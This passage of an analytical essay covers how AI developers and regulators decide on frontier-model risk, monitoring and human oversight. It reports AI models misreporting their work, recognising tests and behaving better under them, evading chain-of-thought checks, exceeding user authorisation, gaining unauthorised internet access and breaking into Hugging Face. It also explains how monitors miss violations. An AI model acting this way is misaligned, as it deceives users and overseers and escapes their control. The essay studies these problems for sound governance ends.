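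This argument can greatly change the decision. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit by pausing and would lose 50 in a catastrophe. It should then pause if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. If rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway in 80% of cases, pausing prevents only a fifth of the loss, and the threshold rises to 1/(0.2 × 50) = 10%. If every developer reasons this way, none pauses at a 5% probability, although a joint pause would leave each better off. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and cites it as the reason it no longer promises to keep its own risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do.

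Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it believes it has lost the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. It may pause in other circumstances but does not commit to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, prefers this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep, but worries that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

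Anthropic defines its risk thresholds by what a model can do, such as whether a well-funded team could use it in place of the few experts able to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require, but dropped the lists because it found them too rigid. For models above a threshold, its policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Arguments also can't be tested for calibration the way a forecaster's probabilities can.

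The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the executives have already decided, whereas the 1983 committee on federal risk assessment wanted agencies to publish their assessments before deciding. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and calls the practice an experiment.

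At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This reporting channel is narrower than formal dissent at NASA, which also covers decisions that follow every rule but that an engineer thinks are wrong.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, separates advice from decisions more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development,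 even if it has no plans to release the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Role of the board | Learns of the decision; approves it if marginal risk is central | A committee oversees decisions |
| Outsiders | Review some Risk Reports, usually after the decision | Test some models before release |

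In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It said that its older framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced that it was rewriting the older framework because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

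In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model responsible. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had used a forecast of the model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it, so the error left the company without the evidence that would have corrected the forecast.

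OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September an agent in training gained limited, unauthorised internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

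OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to foresee. A newly trained model also has no failure record.

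### Where AI does the analysis

At OpenAI, AI does the first two stages of monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal signals as it generates each token, which is a word or part of one. If they detect something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events. Likely breaches of important security limits go to safety, security and research staff. According to Help Net Security, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity that OpenAI monitors.

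Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, unlike during Columbia's flight. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, so a dangerous run could last about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Its training guidelines recommend pausing the run automatically for the most urgent alerts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Pausing without human approval is easy to justify because a false alarm usually only delays the run.

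Developers want automated investigators because these systems reduce the number of alerts people must review, but they can also dismiss real violations. Suppose models run a million sessions, ten of which involve a serious violation, and classifiers flag 95% of the violations and 0.1% of the harmless sessions. That produces about 1,010 alerts, which would take people about 500 hours to review at half an hour each. If an AI investigator dismisses 99% of the false alerts but also 10% of the true ones, people review only about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real. However, an average of 1.45 of the ten violations never reach a person, because the classifiers miss 0.5 and the investigator dismisses 0.95.

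AI also helps prepare training data and test sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a frontier model. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that AI agents clean up the data and that people review the results. They also recommend using partly trained versions of the model to search the sandboxes for weaknesses. The developer must first analyse whether the search is safe. A capable model may find weaknesses that people would miss, but a search that finds none is reassuring only if the model tried hard and reported everything it found.

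Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, unusual training data and worrying behaviour by insiders. It counts its own AI systems among the insiders, so one Claude model could check another's work. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being able to deceive people and hide evidence. In that case, analysts should consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect".

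Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold twice between February and July 2026. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic says the concept is hard to define, which is believable, but the revisions matter because the threshold also determines when the company must have an outside review.

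### When the checker shares the fault

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so a model that checks another may have the same blind spots. Both can fail for a single reason, like the reactor's two diesel generators.

Suppose a checking model misses 20% of serious problems. Three independent checkers would all miss the same problem only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, they all miss it with probability

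0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)³ ≈ 10%.

Adding more copies can't bring the figure below 10%. A checker from another developer or a person using a different method might, as long as their blind spots are different. A developer can find out how many problems its checkers miss by planting faults and counting the ones they don't catch. Anthropic plans to do something similar for its alignment assessments by having adversarial testers try out its methods of auditing models.

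A model may also misreport its results, which would make it a poor analyst even if it had no blind spots. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with two new models in November. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose a developer asks such a model to repair a broken test and summarise the results. If the model drops a fifth of the test cases because they won't run and doesn't mention it, the score may look normal, and a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about the missing cases. Someone has to compare the summary with the raw records to catch the omission. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, which makes that comparison possible.

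### What a good test result is worth

Unlike a sample of heat shield, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. If it recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in real use, and the developer will then underestimate the risk. The quotations from OpenAI's card also show that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

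We can estimate how much recognition weakens a good result. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. Safe models always pass the tests, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise them passes only 5% of the time. Let r be the chance that an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well because of it. An unsafe model then passes with probability m = r + 0.05(1 − r), and

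P(unsafe | passed) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

| r | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If r is 100%, passing the test leaves the chance that the model is unsafe unchanged. A decision maker who accepts at most a 2% chance of an unsafe model needs r to be below about 14%. OpenAI's guidelines sensibly recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which recognition blocks further training. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the recognition rate alone is not enough to estimate r. A developer must also find out how much recognition changes what the model does.

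A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra already did this. Counting the cases in which a model mentions the test therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. He goes too far in concluding that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, since signs of recognition can increase while the recognition rate is still well under 100%. But he is right that an unchanged alignment score should reassure us less if recognition has increased. In the example, the same pass leaves a 3.1% risk when r is 25% and a 5.5% risk when r is 50%.

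Developers often look for recognition in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading checks on this reasoning in some tests, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. The training guidelines recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, because training could otherwise reward a model for reasoning that looks good to the grader, and the reasoning would no longer be useful as a warning.

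More realistic tests may help, because they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. It also covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. Outside testers have different interests from the developer, but a model might recognise their tests too.

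A model recognizing that it is being tested doesn't weaken a bad result in the same way. If a model misleads people in a test where it has every reason to behave well, that is strong evidence of a problem. OpenAI had a result of this kind in September.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news and interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

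GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. But it did not always report its work accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised without asking. In some cases it used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

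Jain told the Journal that it is hard to train a model to persist without overstepping. For example, an agent updating a hospital's appointment system might find that it can't open one of the databases. Stopping to ask may delay the job until morning, while finding another way in would finish the job but may expose patients' records. How sure the agent should be that it has permission before it continues depends on how harmful it would be to stop needlessly or to overstep, which varies from task to task. Training that rewards only finished jobs doesn't account for the harm of overstepping.

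Some of the evidence is known only through the press. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, written with the news agency AFP, quotes Jain's judgment as a company statement. The claim that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and the detail that it did worse in two safety evaluations both come from the Journal's report. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the report didn't name the evaluations. Without the names and scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a preset limit or executives made a judgment based on mixed results.

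Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. They don't establish whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership decides. Jain described a failure of behaviour, while the framework's High and Critical levels concern capability. OpenAI said the decision was separate from its September halt to training, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The company plans to investigate what made the model worse and hopes to build later models on the same base.

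On the reported evidence, shelving the model was reasonable. The previous version was still available, so users lost only the improvements. Restricting access would not have helped much, because a model that misreports its own work is a danger even to careful customers. Restricting access can work when the main danger is misuse, because the developer can choose its customers. Anthropic had cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because it was good at finding flaws in software, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June.

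Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The case gives his argument only limited support, because safety and commercial interest partly pointed the same way, since customers don't want an agent that misleads them about its work. His argument is stronger for a model that its users like but that puts other people at risk. The developer would lose sales by holding it back, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm from its release.

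OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. The company had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2's reporting was also worse than GPT-6 Astra's in one way, since it more often left out known obstacles. The two decisions could still be consistent if GPT-6.2 reports its work much better than GPT-6.1 did. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the limit OpenAI applied to each, to judge whether the company had fixed the problem or accepted more of it.

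## Legal duties of the people who oversee a machine

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly wrote the rules that govern their own releases. The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties on companies that sell or use AI for certain dangerous jobs, including a duty to make sure people can oversee it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

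The Act divides most of these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. When a hospital buys software that reads mammograms, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as keeping the electricity supply safe. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale.

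The table draws on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, and on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Use of AI | Where the Act lists it | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
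| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances, emergency triage | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, pressure equipment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains, ships, machinery | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; each industry has its own law |
| Weather forecasting, satellite collision avoidance | Not named in either annex | Probably never |

The Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

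The exact scope of Annex III is unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity grids. In one, software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown is high-risk. In another, software that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is only one precaution among several and a person decides what to do. But a person also decides what to do in the first example.

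The European Commission also reasons in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that a false warning creates no outage. This ignores the opposite error, in which the machine fails to warn operators who have come to rely on its warnings. Oddly, under the draft, putting a person between the machine and the grid can help exempt the machine from the rules on human oversight. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

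### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

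According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
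- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This allows a system to act without a human in the loop to approve its decisions, as long as someone can monitor and stop it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There may be exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require two people to confirm a system's reading of a mammogram.

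A stop button is useful only if stopping is safe. Software that is halfway through moving load from one power line to another may do more damage by stopping than by finishing, so the provider has to work out in advance what a safe state would be.

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but not to show that overseers resist it. Awareness may not help much, since clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the law for concentrating on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to deal with causes in design and context. Even if a provider adds a warning to the screen, the employer still decides how many alerts each person has to handle.

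Inspectors will also struggle to enforce Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

### What the provider must disclose about accuracy

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. Article 13 requires the instructions to include any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate. Where relevant, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people and the information needed to interpret its output.

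This nearly requires a statement of the tested range. Under such a rule, the instructions for Crater would probably have needed a warning that no test piece was larger than three cubic inches.

But neither article requires the system to give a confidence level for each case, or requires those levels to be calibrated if it does. An overall accuracy figure means little when faults are as rare as dangerous satellite approaches. A useful declaration would give the share of faults that the software misses.

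Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and probability thresholds it has set beforehand, and to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number for acceptable risk, so the provider decides before sale how much risk to accept on behalf of others.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative.

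Authority is an important condition for effective oversight. An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation can't really override the system. Columbia's engineers had a similar problem when they knew they needed photographs but couldn't order them.

The employer must also monitor the system. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers before introducing the system, and keep the system's automatic records for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

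The Omnibus weakened a separate training duty that covers all kinds of AI. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems.

### An operator approves a wrong recommendation

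Suppose that in 2029 a regional electricity grid's control room uses software that detects anomalies and recommends when to shut down a line. The provider put the software on the market after the duties started. One day the software classifies a rising temperature reading as a sensor fault and recommends keeping the line in service. The operator approves. But the reading is correct, the line fails, and a patient at home dies when their ventilator loses power. The software would be high-risk under the Commission's draft examples because it supports shutdown decisions.

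Investigators should first find out whether the provider had tested the software in heatwaves. If it had not, or if the software performed badly, the instructions should have included a warning. The provider should also have shown the temperature reading beside the recommendation and given the operator a way to reject it.

The employer must train the person overseeing the software, give her the authority to reject its recommendations and support her properly. If the software makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48. If two of the 200 are wrong and she chooses which to check at random, about 1.5 of the wrong ones will go unchecked on average. Confidence scores that reliably separate right recommendations from wrong ones would help her pick the doubtful cases, but being aware of automation bias would not give her time to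 check the other 152. Article 26's "necessary support" could mean more staff or fewer alerts, but courts have yet to interpret it.

A death is a serious incident if the system contributed to it, even indirectly. An employer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

The operator has no duties under these articles, because an employee who uses a system under her employer's authority is normally neither a provider nor a deployer. Her obligations come from her contract, any professional rules and national law, and she could face discipline or prosecution under them. The articles also don't settle who must pay compensation. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

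### The American rule on clinical software

In the United States, software can be exempt from medical-device regulation if a doctor is able to check its recommendations. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the agency had issued three weeks earlier.

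Software can count as a device, which the agency regulates, if it fails any of four conditions, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must not analyse medical images, signals or certain patterns. It must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must also be to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

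According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends meeting the last condition by having the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The agency also considers how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent, because a doctor in a hurry may not be able to review anything. But it has not defined which decisions count as urgent, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

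Software that reads mammograms fails the condition on images, no matter how well a radiologist can check it. The Ohio State tool that predicts patient emergencies would probably fail because of the time pressure.

Machine learning does not by itself make software a device, according to the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). A simple learned model can meet the condition on independent review, because a doctor can check the basis for its prediction and correct it. Suppose a model fitted to past patients puts the log-odds of a drug reaction at −3, plus 1 if the patient is over 75 and 1.5 if he has kidney disease. An 80-year-old whose record lists kidney disease has log-odds of −0.5, a risk of 38%. If his doctor knows that the kidney disease entry is a mistake, she can remove that term, which lowers the log-odds to −2 and the risk to 12%.

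A neural network with thousands of inputs is harder to review, because even if its developer disclosed everything the agency recommends, the doctor might still not know why it estimated this patient's risk at 38%. But "basis" could also mean the medical grounds for a recommendation. If a language model suggests a drug and cites a guideline and two blood tests, the doctor can read the guideline and the test results without following the model's calculations.

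This does not work if the network relies on a pattern that no doctor knows about. The doctor can then judge the prediction only by the model's past accuracy, as the National Hurricane Center did when it followed DeepMind's predicted path for Isaias. A learned model therefore meets the condition more easily when its predictions rest on what doctors could have worked out themselves than when they rest on something new to them.

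The condition also concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer can design and label a product for independent review without proving that busy doctors do the review. In the Ohio State experiment, pointing out the relevant data did little to protect nurses from a misleading prediction.

The EU requires human review in addition to testing, documentation and other duties, while the United States can accept it as a reason not to regulate medical software as a device. If doctors review the software's output less than the law assumes, patients have fewer other protections under the American rule.

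### Oversight that exists mainly on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that lawmakers who require oversight have not examined their assumption that people can supervise algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules fail to help and also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because an agency can answer doubts about a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would make institutions responsible instead. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, and then submit it to democratic review.

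The argument is stronger against the American exemption than against the AI Act, which also requires providers to test their systems and reduce risks through design. But it does apply to the draft guidance on electricity grids, where having a person present helps exempt a system from those duties.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, but it was easy to blame the accident on pilot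 error alone.

In the grid example, the records would show the operator's name and the minute she approved the recommendation. They would be less likely to show who decided that one person could handle 200 recommendations a shift, or who chose not to test the software in a heatwave, so an inquiry that starts from the records will identify the operator first.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The paper says the phrase fits a control system in which a person receives information from a machine and sends commands back to it. In most decision systems the person cannot send commands back in this way, so the phrase hides what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference.

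Some protections in EU data protection law apply only to "solely" automated decisions, and the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. A company could therefore gain legally by giving someone a nominal part in the decision.

The point about incentives matters more than the one about the metaphor, because a phrase can be useful without describing a literal loop if its users define it. Wilson and colleagues also go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That analysis found that people using AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people working alone. If a model's accuracy rises from 73% to 90% and the accuracy of people using it rises from 69% to 80%, the gap grows but the decisions still improve.

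*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps prompting users for permission. Users get tired and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time they also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers then use these careless approvals as training data, the agent may learn from them.

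Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and build displays that help people catch up on what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising the underlying work. These proposals would make the AI Act's vague requirement to support overseers more specific.

Much of their evidence comes from programmers, essay writers and users' own accounts, and they describe some of it as early. It makes the decline plausible, but it doesn't show how fast a grid operator or a nurse would lose the ability to oversee an agent. They claim that current products and workplaces undermine oversight, but not that oversight is hopeless.

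### What a named person can add

The main reply to these critics is that a named person, unlike software, can answer for a decision, as an engineer does by signing an estimate. But this justifies holding an operator responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise the inquiry should name the manager who set her workload or the executive who accepted the software's remaining risk, since the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who clicked "approve".

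The other reply is that people catch some errors, as the Swedish radiologists presumably did when they dismissed most of the software's extra-high-risk flags. But overseers also reject good advice. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects. She reduces the number of errors only if

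e · c > (1 − e) · f.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the overseer catches half of these but rejects 1% of the correct ones. The machine alone makes 100 errors. With the overseer there are 149, made up of 50 that she missed and 99 that she introduced. She may still be worth having. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 10 units of harm and rejecting a correct one does 1, she reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 599.

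Supporters of oversight therefore need to measure c and f under real workloads and fatigue. An employer could plant errors among the recommendations in a simulator. If operators caught 50 of 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The employer should repeat the test after a year or two, because Mitchell and colleagues expect the rate to fall.

Experiments in which people follow bad advice support Green's claim about human ability, but not his claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. To test that second claim, researchers could compare what similar agencies buy with and without such a rule. To support Elish's account, they would need a broad set of accidents, including some in which investigators blamed the designer or the employer, not only cases chosen because an operator was blamed. The AI Act's incident reports could provide some of these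 cases from December 2027, if they record how much time and information the overseer had.
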